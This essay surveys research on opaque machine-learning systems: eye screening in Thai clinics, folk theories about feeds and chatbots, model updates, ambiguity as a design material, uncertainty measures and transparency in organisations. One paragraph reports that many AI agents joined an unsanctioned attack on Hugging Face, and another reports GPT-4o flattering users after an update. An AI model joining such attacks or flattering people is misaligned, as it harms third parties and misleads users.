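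The network was technically opaque, but explaining its readings would not have fixed the lighting or the slow connection. The engineers had sensibly designed the system to reject poor photographs, but nobody intended a fifth of the pictures to fail or nurses to steer patients away. These problems arose from the combination of the rejection rule, the lighting, the slow connection and the distance to the hospital, so a laboratory test on good photographs could not have revealed them. Most of the researchers worked for Google, which had no obvious interest in reporting these problems, so their account is fairly credible.

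*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* later reported on 7,651 patients in the national screening programme. The system was 94.7 per cent accurate at detecting disease that threatened sight. It also referred 31.5 per cent of the patients, including people with unreadable photographs as well as people with signs of disease. A highly accurate system can therefore still cause many wasted journeys. As a rough illustration, a system that rejects 21 of every 100 photographs and reads 95 per cent of the rest correctly gives correct readings for only 75 of the original 100.

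Groups of AI agents have also behaved in ways that nobody specified. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief Independent Investigation of Agents' Behavior, Reasoning and Collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unsanctioned attack on the company Hugging Face. OpenAI and Redwood Research also published reports on the incident. Together, the reports show that such behaviour can happen, but not how often.

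### Folk theories about chatbots

Chatbots are opaque in all three ways Burrell describes. Companies keep details of the models secret, most users have no technical training, and the networks are hard even for experts to understand. Unlike a news feed, a chatbot will answer a question about how it works, but the answer may be false, as it was when a model described how it did arithmetic.

Xingyi Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, interviewed 21 people about chatbots that connect to other services. Some of these chatbots, such as Google's Gemini, connect to services run by the same company, while others, such as ChatGPT, connect to services run by other companies. Participants had simpler and more consistent ideas about the second kind, trusted it more and worried less about it. A simple idea of where one's data goes may be inaccurate, so this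 trust is a poor guide to which product is safer.

For *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over a year. People compared AI to things such as a tool, a brain or a thief, and their metaphors became warmer and more human during that time. The metaphors helped predict how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. A metaphor contains less detail than a folk theory, but it can create expectations in the same way. People may expect a chatbot to have looked up its answer if they think of it as a search engine, or to be the same next week if they think of it as a friend.

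### When a model changes

Companies often fail to meet the second expectation. In February 2023, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika stopped it from having erotic conversations. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2024) found in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* that users felt their companion had lost its identity. Those who felt this more strongly were more likely to mourn the loss and to value the new version less. Update compatibility would not measure this kind of loss, because it counts how many of the old model's correct answers the new model also gets right.

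Companies are sometimes surprised by their own systems too. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model most ChatGPT users had, and it began to flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that its tests before release had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers had felt it was slightly off. The company thought the flattery came from several changes combined, including a new use of people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. If so, users who rewarded answers they liked helped to produce the behaviour that other users complained about.

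In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, with almost no notice. Users protested, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. *Please, Don't Kill the Only Model That Still Feels Human* (Huiqian Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Some people had built their working routines around GPT-4o, and others were attached to it as a companion. Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned private complaints into a collective campaign. Because the posts come from people who cared enough to protest, they cannot show how many users preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. This figure understates demand, because free users could not choose GPT-4o.

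The protesters wanted notice of the change and a way to keep the old model, and only the company could provide either. An explanation of GPT-5's answers would not have helped them.

### When a false theory is good enough

A folk theory can be false and still lead people to act sensibly. The classic example comes from *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), in which the anthropologist Willett Kempton described people who think a thermostat works like a car's accelerator, so that a higher setting makes the furnace burn harder. This is wrong for an ordinary furnace, which burns at the same rate until the house reaches the chosen temperature. But the theory correctly implies that a lower setting uses less fuel, so people who believe it have good reason to turn the heating down at night. They go wrong when they come home to a cold house and set the thermostat to 30 degrees to warm the house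 faster.

The theories about Yelp are similar. Adding detail to a review takes a few minutes and helps readers even if it doesn't affect the filter. Other false theories do more harm. Eslami and colleagues mention Facebook users who blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures, when the pictures actually kept appearing because other people liked them. Drivers who mistook distant requests for errors refused them and lowered their acceptance rates. A restaurant owner who believes that Yelp punishes businesses for not advertising may pay for advertisements that have no effect on the filter.

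People can correct a theory only if they find out when it fails, which can be hard, as the ride-hailing drivers' online forums show. A new driver with an average rating of 4.63 after 38 rides asked how to raise it and got about 50 comments within two hours. Drivers who asked such questions often reported later that the advice had worked. But a driver who asks for help after an unlucky start will probably see her average rise whatever she does, so these reports are weak evidence that the advice helped. When drivers asked why they had been sent a distant request, nobody on the forum knew, and they got sympathy and jokes instead. As with the random meter, people could test their ideas but couldn't tell whether they were right.

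DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, studied LGBTQ+ people who took particular care over how they presented themselves online. They had to guess how each platform worked in order to decide what to post, and even a correct theory could go out of date when the platform changed. A wrong guess about who will see a post can seriously harm someone who has not come out to their family. False theories seem to help mainly when the action they recommend takes little effort and would be sensible anyway. When a mistake is harmful and people cannot see its effects, they need accurate information from the company.

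### Separating causes from coincidences

Most of these studies had no comparison group, so they cannot show what would have happened otherwise. The Facebook users who said they had changed their habits had just spent up to three hours discussing the feed with researchers, and might have said the same after discussing any aspect of Facebook for that long. A better test would show the hidden posts to a random half of the participants and record what everyone did afterwards. Eslami and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they call for an experiment with a control group. Facebook has the best records for such a test but may not want to share them.

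People's stated intentions are even weaker evidence. After the Yelp interviews, six of the 15 participants said they would tailor future reviews to the filter, for instance by adding pictures or writing longer reviews. About half said they would use Yelp less or leave. The researchers did not follow up with them.

T. Ravichandran and colleagues, in *Review Moderation Transparency and Online Reviews* (2023), examined what reviewers did after Yelp disclosed more about its filter. They compared the change in reviews on Yelp with the change over the same period on TripAdvisor, a rival site. Relative to TripAdvisor's, Yelp's reviews became fewer, shorter and more negative. This is better evidence than the interviews that the disclosure affected reviewing, provided that nothing else affected only one of the sites at the time. The drop in numbers fits what the interview participants who talked of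 leaving had said, but the others had promised to write longer reviews, not shorter ones. The comparison cannot show whether the same people began to write less or those who wrote the longest reviews had left.

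## Uncertainty and ambiguity as materials for design

Most researchers who found that people could not understand or predict a system treated this as a problem to solve. A smaller group in HCI thinks designers can use a system's uncertainty. They call machine learning a design material, meaning something whose properties a designer learns by working with it. Their evidence is mainly objects they have made and interpretations of objects made by others, so it should be judged by different standards from experimental results.

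### Making something in order to learn from it

In research through design, researchers make an object to learn from making it and from seeing what people do with it. *AttentionBender* (2026) describes the method as treating "the act of making as a primary mode of inquiry" and applies it to a model that generates video. The method suits questions that are hard to turn into measurements, such as how an artist comes to understand a model over many attempts.

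An early example is the Drift Table, which Gaver and others (2004) built and lent to volunteers for several weeks. It is a coffee table with a small round window in the top that shows aerial photographs of the British landscape drifting slowly past. The direction and speed depend on the weight of whatever is on the table. The table has no task to complete, so tests of speed or accuracy would not apply. By watching volunteers use it at home, the researchers learned more about how people explore something for no practical purpose.

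A project like this usually produces a concept or an example for other designers. It can show that a certain kind of object is possible and how somebody responded to it, but not how common that response is. A second team might build a different table and reach different conclusions without refuting the first.

### Ambiguity as a resource

Gaver, Beaver and Benford (2003) argued in *Ambiguity as a resource for design* that ambiguity can be useful because people who have to work out what something means become more involved with it. Most interface advice instead aims for a single meaning, so that everyone who sees a button knows what it does. Gaver and colleagues locate ambiguity in the relationship between a person and a thing. A blurred photograph, for example, is ambiguous only if someone can interpret it in more than one way.

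"Ambiguity as a Resource for Design" distinguishes ambiguity of information, of context and of relationship. A display has ambiguity of information if it presents data vaguely, or more precisely than the data justify. For example, a kitchen screen might report a 72.4 per cent chance of an argument this evening. Nobody would believe the figure, but the family might start to discuss what the sensors had picked up. Ambiguity of context arises when an object appears where people don't expect it, like the urinal that Marcel Duchamp submitted to an art exhibition in 1917 as *Fountain*. Ambiguity of relationship arises when people are unsure of their role, as when a gallery visitor cannot tell whether a camera is there for security or for visitors to perform to.

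In *Against Ambiguity*, Stacey and Eckert (2003) object that the supposed benefits of ambiguity rest on a confusion. They were writing about designers who work in teams and constantly pass on vague or provisional ideas, and they think these designers should express that uncertainty as clearly as possible. If an architect draws a wall with a loose, sketchy line, the engineer needs to know whether the wall can move by a metre or the architect just drew it quickly.

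The two positions are compatible if they apply to different readers. A visitor can misread *Fountain* without losing anything, but an engineer who misreads a drawing may put a pipe in the wrong place. In *De-signing Ambiguity*, Dyer and Petersen (2021) criticise Gaver and colleagues on another point, arguing that ambiguity arises first, and more intensely, early in designing, before any user has an object to interpret.

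### Categories that nobody expected

In *Ontological Surprises*, Leahu (2016) took a similar attitude to neural networks. He analysed Inceptionism, a 2015 project in which Google engineers used networks trained to recognise images to produce them. The engineers started from random noise and gradually changed the pixels to raise the network's score for a chosen category, while keeping neighbouring pixels similar, as in real photographs. When they chose dumbbells, the pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached.

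The engineers saw the arms as a sign that the network had not quite learned what a dumbbell is, perhaps because its training pictures always showed somebody holding one. Leahu takes such surprising output to suggest that networks could trace relations between things as well as recognise the things themselves, and he proposes systems that do both. He also wants designers to remain open to ontological surprises, cases where a network divides up the world differently from how people do.

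Whether the arm counts as an error depends on the purpose. A stocktaking app for a gym needs to recognise a dumbbell on a rack, and a network that has learned dumbbells and arms together may miss it. Someone studying how people photograph exercise could treat the arm as a result, but it would be a result about the training photographs and might not hold elsewhere. The dumbbell is an easy case because everyone knows that people lift dumbbells. If a network linked two things that nobody had connected before, researchers would need other evidence to tell a discovery from an accident of the data.

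### Two kinds of uncertainty, measured in bits

*Machine Learning Processes as Sources of Ambiguity* (Sivertsen, Salimbeni and colleagues, 2024) uses "uncertainty" for a property of the computation and "ambiguity" for the audience's relationship to the result. Engineers can calculate some of a model's uncertainty without considering how people interpret its output, but ambiguity depends on that interpretation.

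Machine-learning researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from noise or overlap in the data, such as a blurred photograph or a newsletter that half of its readers consider spam. Model (epistemic) uncertainty arises because training produces one of many models that would fit the data about equally well. Those models may make different predictions for new cases, especially cases unlike the training examples. Collecting more examples reduces model uncertainty but not data uncertainty.

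Engineers can estimate the two separately by training several models and comparing their outputs. Suppose two spam filters each give a probability *p* that a message is spam. Entropy measures, in bits, how undecided a probability is:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

It is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when *p* is 0.5. The total uncertainty about a message is the entropy of the filters' average probability. The data uncertainty is the average of the filters' separate entropies. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the model uncertainty, which measures how much the filters disagree:

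model uncertainty = H(average *p*) − average H(*p*)

| First filter | Second filter | Average | Total (bits) | Data uncertainty (bits) | Model uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

When both filters give 0.5, each has an entropy of 1 bit. This equals the total, so all the uncertainty is in the data. When one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, their average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but each filter's own entropy is only about 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits come from disagreement between the filters.

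An app that shows only the average would report 50 per cent for all three messages, although they need different designs. If both filters give 0.5, the app could ask the recipient, since people differ about such messages and further training would not remove the uncertainty. If the filters give 0.99 and 0.01, the engineers should find out why they disagree and collect more messages of that kind.

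This calculation covers only the trained models. If both filters were trained on the same mislabelled messages, both may give the wrong answer a probability of 0.99, and the calculation will show almost no uncertainty of either kind. Data uncertainty also depends on the filter's inputs, and adding whether the recipient had subscribed to the newsletter might remove most of it. Neither figure measures unpredictability, because a user who sees only that her message went to junk may be equally surprised whatever the filters' probabilities were.

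### Machine learning as target and as material

Benjamin and colleagues proposed in 2021 that designers should use both kinds of uncertainty as material. In their view, some design research had used machine learning for design, for instance to personalise a product. Other research had used design for machine learning, as in explainable AI, where researchers designed explanations of a model's output. They object that this second approach makes the model the target of the design, treats its uncertainty as something "to be explained away", and overlooks what a designer could build with it.

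This describes much of the experimental work fairly well, since those researchers compared ways of explaining a finished model. But Benjamin and colleagues also drew on explainability research, which often distinguishes data uncertainty from model uncertainty. Some researchers in that field had built displays of uncertainty. Benjamin had worked on one himself, which draws a clustering model's groups as a landscape. Points that the model assigns confidently lie on peaks, and doubtful ones on slopes. Displays like this use a model's uncertainty to show people where to be careful.

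Benjamin and colleagues studied what uncertainty does in everyday life using post-phenomenology, a school in the philosophy of technology founded by Don Ihde. Its main claim is that technologies affect what people notice and which actions seem open to them, so they are not neutral tools, though they don't determine what people do. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek gives the example of ultrasound, which shows a fetus as a patient and so gives the parents medical decisions to make.

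Post-phenomenologists classify such cases by the person's relation to the technology. People look through glasses, read a thermometer, deal with a cash machine almost as if it were another person, and barely notice the central heating. Benjamin and colleagues write these relations in a shorthand and add the learned model as a separate term. A smart security camera becomes

I (– Camera / (Recognition → [World]) / Home)

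The person lives at home with the camera in the background. Inside the camera, a model interprets a world that its training has already divided into categories, as the square brackets indicate. After writing out a project in this notation, Benjamin and colleagues looked for effects of the model that the project's makers had not discussed. The notation doesn't prove anything, but it reminds the analyst that the model has effects of its own. Benjamin and colleagues admit that their formulas became increasingly convoluted.

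### Four projects and three concepts

They applied this method to four design projects. In the first, James Pierce designed speculative products to study why home security cameras seem creepy. He was concerned with data that leaks into the camera's system from outside, such as when a camera records a neighbour's visitor without the owner intending it. Benjamin and colleagues add a movement in the opposite direction, from the model into the world. A model trained to find people may detect one in a portrait printed on a delivery truck, so the household gets an alert about somebody who isn't there. They call this *pattern leakage*, meaning that the patterns a model has learned can change the world it is supposed to represent.

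Richmond Wong, Nick Merrill and John Chuang wrote a design fiction, which describes an imaginary product in realistic detail. In their story, online workers wear headsets that monitor their brainwaves while they look at possibly harmful images. The headset detects the P300, a spike in brain activity that indicates recognition. The workers worry about detection errors, and some hold their eyelids open to get through more images. Benjamin and colleagues point out that a detector developed in a laboratory might register P300s that never happened when it is used elsewhere. If a social network used it to filter posts, these false detections would affect what people saw, and could even start trends that nobody had chosen.

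The Morse Things, by Ron Wakkary and others, are sets of three bowls that beep as they send one another messages in Morse code. Households lived with them for six weeks. The bowls woke at random intervals, at least once every eight hours. A later paper on the project describes an algorithm that each bowl used to learn when it had reached the most other bowls. One participant kept trying to grab the bowls while they were sending messages, hoping to learn to tell them apart. People found themselves wondering when the next beep would come. Benjamin and colleagues call this effect *futures creep*, meaning that a system's predictions become part of how people experience the present.

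The last project, by Heidi Biggs and Audrey Desjardins, is a stronger example of futures creep. Their Highwater Pants are cycling trousers with legs that roll up or down when the rider enters an area threatened by sea-level rise over the next 30 to 50 years. Riders encountered the forecast during an ordinary ride, when they might otherwise have only read about it once. One cyclist reflected on how different it would be to live there without the waterfront parks. Some riders went looking for the edges of the zones, where the trouser legs kept moving up and down.

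The most general of the three concepts is *thingly uncertainty*. A device with a learned model can act on probabilities, so it can relate to its surroundings in more varied ways than an ordinary thermostat, which switches the heating on at a fixed temperature. Benjamin and colleagues suggest, for example, that a bowl could beep more or less often depending on how uncertain its prediction was. A designer could then treat the threshold at which a device acts as part of the device's character, although engineers usually set it to reduce errors.

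### What the four projects can support

Benjamin and colleagues chose four projects by discussion, looking for variety, from candidates published at two conferences, CHI and DIS (Designing Interactive Systems), between 2015 and 2020. They ran no user study. Two of the four projects were partly the work of Pierce and Merrill, who co-wrote the paper. This gave the team inside knowledge of those projects, but it also made the selection and interpretation less independent than they look.

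In the brainwave project, Wong and colleagues had not named an algorithm, so Benjamin and colleagues assumed a support vector machine, which separates two categories with a boundary, because real P300 detectors often use one. The product does not exist, so their account of how this boundary produces false detections describes one possible version of it.

The concepts also attribute effects to uncertainty that may have other causes. A camera model may detect a person in the portrait on the truck with a probability of 0.99, and other models may agree. This would be a confident mistake, with hardly any uncertainty as measured by the entropy calculation. Biggs and Desjardins enlarged the flood zones on their map to give cyclists more to react to, so the edges that the cyclists explored were partly the researchers' choice. The trouser legs may have moved at those edges because of small GPS errors,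 and would probably have done so even with a perfectly certain forecast.

The same doubt applies to the bowls, because people would also have wondered about the next beep if the bowls had used a random timer. Participants in the pilot study of a random emotion meter found meaning in it even though it used no model. Researchers could separate the explanations with a fairly simple experiment, giving half of the households bowls that learn and the other half bowls that wake at random, then comparing what people report. If the reports did not differ, irregularity would explain futures creep in this case and machine learning would be incidental.

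Pattern leakage has better support from outside the four projects. Some Yelp users planned to write longer reviews because they thought these were more likely to pass the filter. They were responding to their own theories about the filter, not to its real rules. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, treats the general problem mathematically. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper shows that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people's behaviour shifts only slightly in response to a model and the loss function is well behaved. This gives engineers a condition to check, which the design concept does not provide. The concept can help earlier, by prompting a team to ask how its predictions might change the people they describe.

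Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that designers may come to enjoy the look of faulty technology and forget its ethical and political effects. Critics such as the philosopher David Kaplan object more broadly that post-phenomenology studies one person with one gadget and neglects power. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, answer this with the example of people who ask a chatbot to write about their lives. Users dispute, edit and share the text, and such descriptions gradually affect what others consider a normal way to present oneself. The example shows that an apparently private exchange can have public consequences. It is less convincing as an answer about power, because a person who rewrites the chatbot's description of her has no say in how the company trains the next model.

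### Monsters and images made by the eye

Designers can also approach opaque systems through metaphor. In *Monsters, Metaphors, and Machine Learning* (2020), Graham Dove and Anne-Laure Fayard note that people tend to see machine learning as either wonderful or threatening, and often picture the threat as a monster. Newspapers had similarly called genetically modified crops "Frankenstein foods". Dove and Fayard work with the metaphor, pointing out that monsters have long been ambiguous creatures on the border between categories, which makes them useful for thinking about a technology that is hard to classify.

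An early design workshop on how machine learning might support students' mental health tried using monsters as a metaphor. In *Love Your Monsters* (2011), the sociologist Bruno Latour argued that Frankenstein's crime was abandoning his creature, not creating it. A workshop team with this reading in mind would ask who will look after a model once students are using it, while a team that thinks of monsters only as a danger may ask only whether to build it. The workshop illustrates how the metaphor can start discussion, but it does not establish that services designed with it are better for students.

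The Entoptic Field Camera takes its metaphor from entoptic phenomena, which are things people see that originate in the eye itself, such as the specks that float across a bright sky. *The Entoptic Field Camera as Metaphor-Driven Research-through-Design with AI Technologies* (Benjamin, Biggs and colleagues, 2023) compares them with what AI adds to photographs. Phones already use AI to improve pictures, usually without the photographer noticing. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, describes a related prototype, the Entoptic Field Monitor, which passes live video through a generative adversarial network. This kind of model is trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Someone standing in front of the monitor sees an approximation of the room, made from patterns in the training data.

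This prototype demonstrates pattern leakage more directly than the earlier cases because its designers built the system themselves and did not have to guess what model it contained. It also shows a process that people normally overlook. However, its exaggeration limits what researchers can infer. A viewer might be disturbed when her kitchen dissolves into something that only resembles a kitchen, but researchers can learn little from that reaction about how a phone that slightly smooths her skin affects her.

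### Nine artworks

Artists have more freedom than product designers to make things that behave strangely. Sivertsen and colleagues studied nine artworks that use neural networks to classify or generate images, and asked whether the artists had introduced ambiguity through the choice of data, the training of the model or its application.

For *POSTcard Landscapes from Lanzarote*, the artists Varvara & Mar used public photographs of the island to train two models, one on images representing a tourist's view and the other on images representing a local view. Each model produced a video of shifting shapes that sometimes resemble a landscape or an aeroplane. The artists made their main decision when they divided the photographs. In *Learning to See*, Memo Akten introduced ambiguity when he applied the models, feeding live video of pens, cloth and phone chargers to models trained on pictures of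 waves, flowers and fire. The objects then appeared on screen as moving waves or flames. Akten's work depends on this mismatch between training data and input, which an engineer would avoid because it tends to make model uncertainty high.

Sivertsen and colleagues call this *ambiguity of process* and add it to the three kinds Gaver and colleagues described. They conclude that designers should treat the stages of machine learning as design materials instead of leaving them to engineers as technical details. They also question whether dependability and explainability should always be goals.

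*ImageNet Roulette*, by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, shows that a strange output can reveal a real fault. The app labelled faces in visitors' uploaded photographs using categories from ImageNet, one of the most widely used collections of training images. It labelled Hillary Clinton a flautist and gave other people racist slurs or the label "rape suspect". In September 2019, as the project attracted attention online, ImageNet's researchers announced that they would remove about 600,000 pictures of people. They had already been reviewing the labels, so the artwork was probably not the only reason.

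The app gave viewers a puzzling label, but they needed to know where the labels came from to see what was wrong, so it relied on both ambiguity and explanation. This combination may be more common among the nine works than in AI art generally, because Sivertsen and colleagues considered only works whose artists had published a technical description. The researchers also chose the works to cover as many kinds of ambiguity as possible, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how often artists aim for it. They interpreted the works themselves, and visitors to an exhibition might not find the same meanings.

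### Working with generative models

Designers can experiment with a generative model without collecting data or training anything. *A Word is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2023) followed people designing with an image generator called Envisage and describes prompts as a design material. One participant asked for the Cheshire Cat from *Alice in Wonderland*, concluded from the results that the model had not learned the character, and then asked for a cat with a large face, smiling and looking at the camera. Others changed their goals after seeing what the model produced, and one pair replaced images they had already chosen because the later ones were better. These people learned what the model could do by using it, as designers do with clay or fabric.

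More uncertainty did not always help, though. In *I Can Embrace and Avoid Vagueness Myself*, Kim, Kim and Han (2024) studied vagueness in fashion design, meaning a lack of detail in an idea. The six fashion professionals they interviewed wanted vagueness at the start, when "feminine" might mean minimal or romantic, and less of it as the garment took shape. Ordinary image generators suit this process poorly because they need a detailed prompt to give good results, and designers who must be specific from the beginning lose the chance to explore.

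CLAY is a system that accepts a vague prompt, suggests several styles within it, and helps the designer narrow the choice. Ten fashion professionals tried both CLAY and the image generator Dall-E. With CLAY, they needed fewer interactions to reach a design and made more active use of the generated images. The study was small, and the researchers were testing their own system, but the result is more specific than a general recommendation of ambiguity. The designers benefited from being able to choose when to be vague, and would presumably have been frustrated by a system that stayed vague throughout.

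In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Yu and colleagues (2025) study conventional outputs rather than surprising ones. They use the word ontology for what people allow themselves to think or talk about, and they examined the answers of four chatbots for assumptions of this kind. When Haghighi asked ChatGPT to draw a tree, it produced a trunk and branches without roots, and roots appeared only after she changed the prompt to emphasise how things are connected. Leahu looked for outputs that depart from human categories, but a model trained on large amounts of human text and images will often return the most conventional category. A user who receives the usual tree has no reason to notice what is missing. Haghighi and colleagues therefore want designers to question these assumptions at every stage of a model's development, and one principle they suggest is to make room for several views of what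 something is.

Other researchers use the internal workings of a generative model as part of their design material. *AttentionBender* manipulates cross-attention, the mechanism through which the words of a prompt influence different parts of a video. It relies on autobiographical design, in which researchers study their own long and expert use of a tool. They may notice problems that a volunteer would miss in an hour, but people who didn't build the tool may experience it differently. Researchers have also remained interested in cameras. *Towards Holistic Prompt Craft* (2025) cites the Entoptic Field Camera, and *Exploring Instant Photography using Generative AI* (2026) uses a device called the UnReality Camera as a design probe, an object that researchers introduce to learn from people's responses.

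### Uncertainty in medicine and credit

One objection is that deliberate uncertainty may suit a gallery or a coffee table but has no place in medicine or lending. This applies fully to one of Benjamin and colleagues' suggestions, exaggerating a model's uncertainty in playful objects, because a medical scanner that did the same would be dangerous. The researchers accept that engineers often have good reasons to reduce uncertainty.

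Dividing settings into playful and serious is too simple, however. Designers would do better to ask who will suffer if the system is wrong, and whether that person has agreed to the risk. A home security camera that mistakes a portrait for a person could lead somebody to call the police, and *ImageNet Roulette* labelled some visitors with a racist slur. The workshop on students' mental health dealt with a serious subject, but no student depended on anything the participants imagined.

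Designers can also use the uncertainty a model already has. Christian Leibig and colleagues tested this in *Leveraging Uncertainty Information from Deep Neural Networks for Disease Detection* (2017), using photographs of the eyes of people with diabetes. When they set aside the network's least certain cases for a doctor to examine, the network performed better on the rest. Suppose a network misreads 100 of 1,000 photographs, and 60 of those mistakes are among the 200 least certain cases. If a doctor reads those 200, the network makes 40 mistakes in the other 800, so its error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent. Forty patients still get a wrong result that looks reliable, and 200 have to wait for a doctor. In the Thai clinics, where a rejected photograph could mean a long journey, designers would have to consider that burden before choosing how many cases to refer.

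A letter refusing someone a loan should not be ambiguous, because the applicant needs to know what the decision means and how to challenge it. Model uncertainty, however, is relevant to the decision. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) showed that models with nearly the same accuracy can give conflicting predictions for the same person. If a bank trains ten equally accurate models and five would refuse an applicant, the outcome depends on which one the bank happens to use. The bank could send such applications to a loan officer and tell the applicants why.

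## Opacity as a matter of organisations and power

If a bank tells a refused applicant that its models disagree, this helps her only if she can get someone to review the decision. Some researchers therefore locate opacity partly outside the model, in the relations between the system, the organisation that runs it and the people it affects. Many of their remedies do not make the model less opaque. These include records of what colleagues did with its advice, notices about outdated rules, and appeals.

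### Seeing a system and being able to act

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the idea that looking inside a system is enough to understand it and hold somebody responsible for it. Seeing the weights may not help anyone understand a model, as Burrell had already shown. A system may also have changed since it made a decision, and an organisation can hide an awkward fact among thousands of published pages. They also argue that disclosure achieves little when nobody has the power to act on it. If ride-hailing drivers learned how the company assigns requests, but had no way to object and nowhere else to work, the company would have little reason to change anything. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the people, rules and institutions around the model, as well as inside it.

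Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, apply this criticism to the AI that public bodies use to decide on benefits or issue parking fines. From David Heald's work on government, they borrow the distinction between nominal transparency, where an organisation merely publishes information, and effective transparency, where the intended audience can understand and use it. A council that publishes the code behind its parking fines is nominally transparent to every driver, but effectively transparent only to those who can program and have time to study the code.

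Murray-Rust and colleagues call transparency meaningful when an organisation can technically produce it, it connects with people's lives, and it gives them some way to act. One of their examples is Turkopticon, a website for people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Amazon's platform gave these workers no way to share information about the employers who commissioned the tasks. Turkopticon let them do so, which helped them avoid bad employers and act together without needing an explanation of Amazon's software.

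### Disclosure for auditors

Defenders of disclosure can answer that it doesn't have to help the affected person directly if it helps someone who can act for her. Rotterdam used a machine learning model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud, and gave journalists from Lighthouse Reports and *Wired* access to it. For *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), they changed one of a recipient's characteristics at a time and watched the risk score. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise it. Few recipients could have run this test on a model with 315 inputs, and the journalists could do so only because they had the model.

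Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only send a system questions sees only what those questions happen to reveal. An auditor who also has the weights can search for failures more efficiently, and one who has the training data and internal documents can look for their causes.

This reply refutes the view that disclosure is useless, but Ananny and Crawford do not hold that view. Their point about power still applies to auditors. Rotterdam had already suspended its model in 2021, after outside reviewers criticised it, so the journalists informed the public about a system no longer in use. An audit changes a running system only if the organisation wants to change it or somebody can force the organisation to do so.

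### A loan refusal with an ordinary explanation

Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Seamful XAI*, describe a loan refusal scenario, which they based on cases they heard about from people who work with automated lending. A bank last updated its model in 2020, when an applicant could have at most three active loans. A 2021 change in regulation raised the limit to five. Ahmed, an excellent customer, has four, and the model turns him down. Nadia, the loan officer, reads the model's explanation and sees nothing wrong with it.

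Researchers usually explain such decisions in a few ways. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) sets out to compare four of them in a loan task: similar past cases, the most influential features, a rule, and a counterfactual, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) gives the example of an applicant who learns that she was refused mainly because of the many credit inquiries on her accounts. She then knows what to avoid, which is useful if the bank's reason is a good one.

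In Ahmed's case it isn't. A list of features would put his four active loans at or near the top, and a counterfactual would show that he would have got the loan if he had only three. Both describe the model correctly. If Ahmed acted on the counterfactual, he might pay off a loan early, at some cost, to satisfy a limit that no longer exists. A rule such as "refuse applicants with more than three active loans" would serve Nadia better, because she might notice that the limit is out of date. So an ordinary explanation can expose this kind of mistake, but only to a reader who knows the current regulation and thinks to check the explanation against it.

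### Who used the advice, when and why

Social transparency means showing people how others have used an AI system's advice. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) developed the idea in four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies. The participants decided they would want to know who had used a system before them, what those users did with its recommendation, when, and why. Earlier users give their reasons in a typed comment.

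The researchers then interviewed 29 people who used, designed or built AI systems, and showed them a mock-up. Each participant played a salesperson setting a price for a client. The AI recommended $100 and listed the factors behind the figure, such as costs and sales targets. They chose a price, read what colleagues had done with the AI's earlier recommendations, and chose again.

After reading the records, 26 of the 29 participants lowered their price. The average fell from $110.70 to $73.80, and the prices moved much closer together. But the researchers had written the records themselves. According to Ehsan and Riedl, the records showed that most colleagues had rejected the AI's price and that a director had sold at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts. There was no client, so there was no correct price. The result therefore shows that people respond to what their colleagues did, but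 not that they made better decisions. The researchers say they did not design the study to measure the size of the effect.

The interviews show why people want such records. The confidence figures in one seller's company pricing tool meant nothing to him, and he could use the tool only because other sellers gave him the background on a client. A director in computer security said that doing nothing was sometimes the safest option, "because you don't know what the machine doesn't know". Colleagues could tell him what was going on elsewhere in the company.

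With social transparency, Nadia might see that the model had refused eight other applicants with four or five loans, that her colleagues had overridden it in six of those cases, and that one of them had written in March, "Limit is five now." She could then override Ahmed's refusal too. This works only because a colleague noticed the problem and wrote it down. If her colleagues had accepted all eight refusals, the record would have made the mistake look like settled practice. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge this danger, noting that people who see others' choices tend to follow the majority or whoever has authority.

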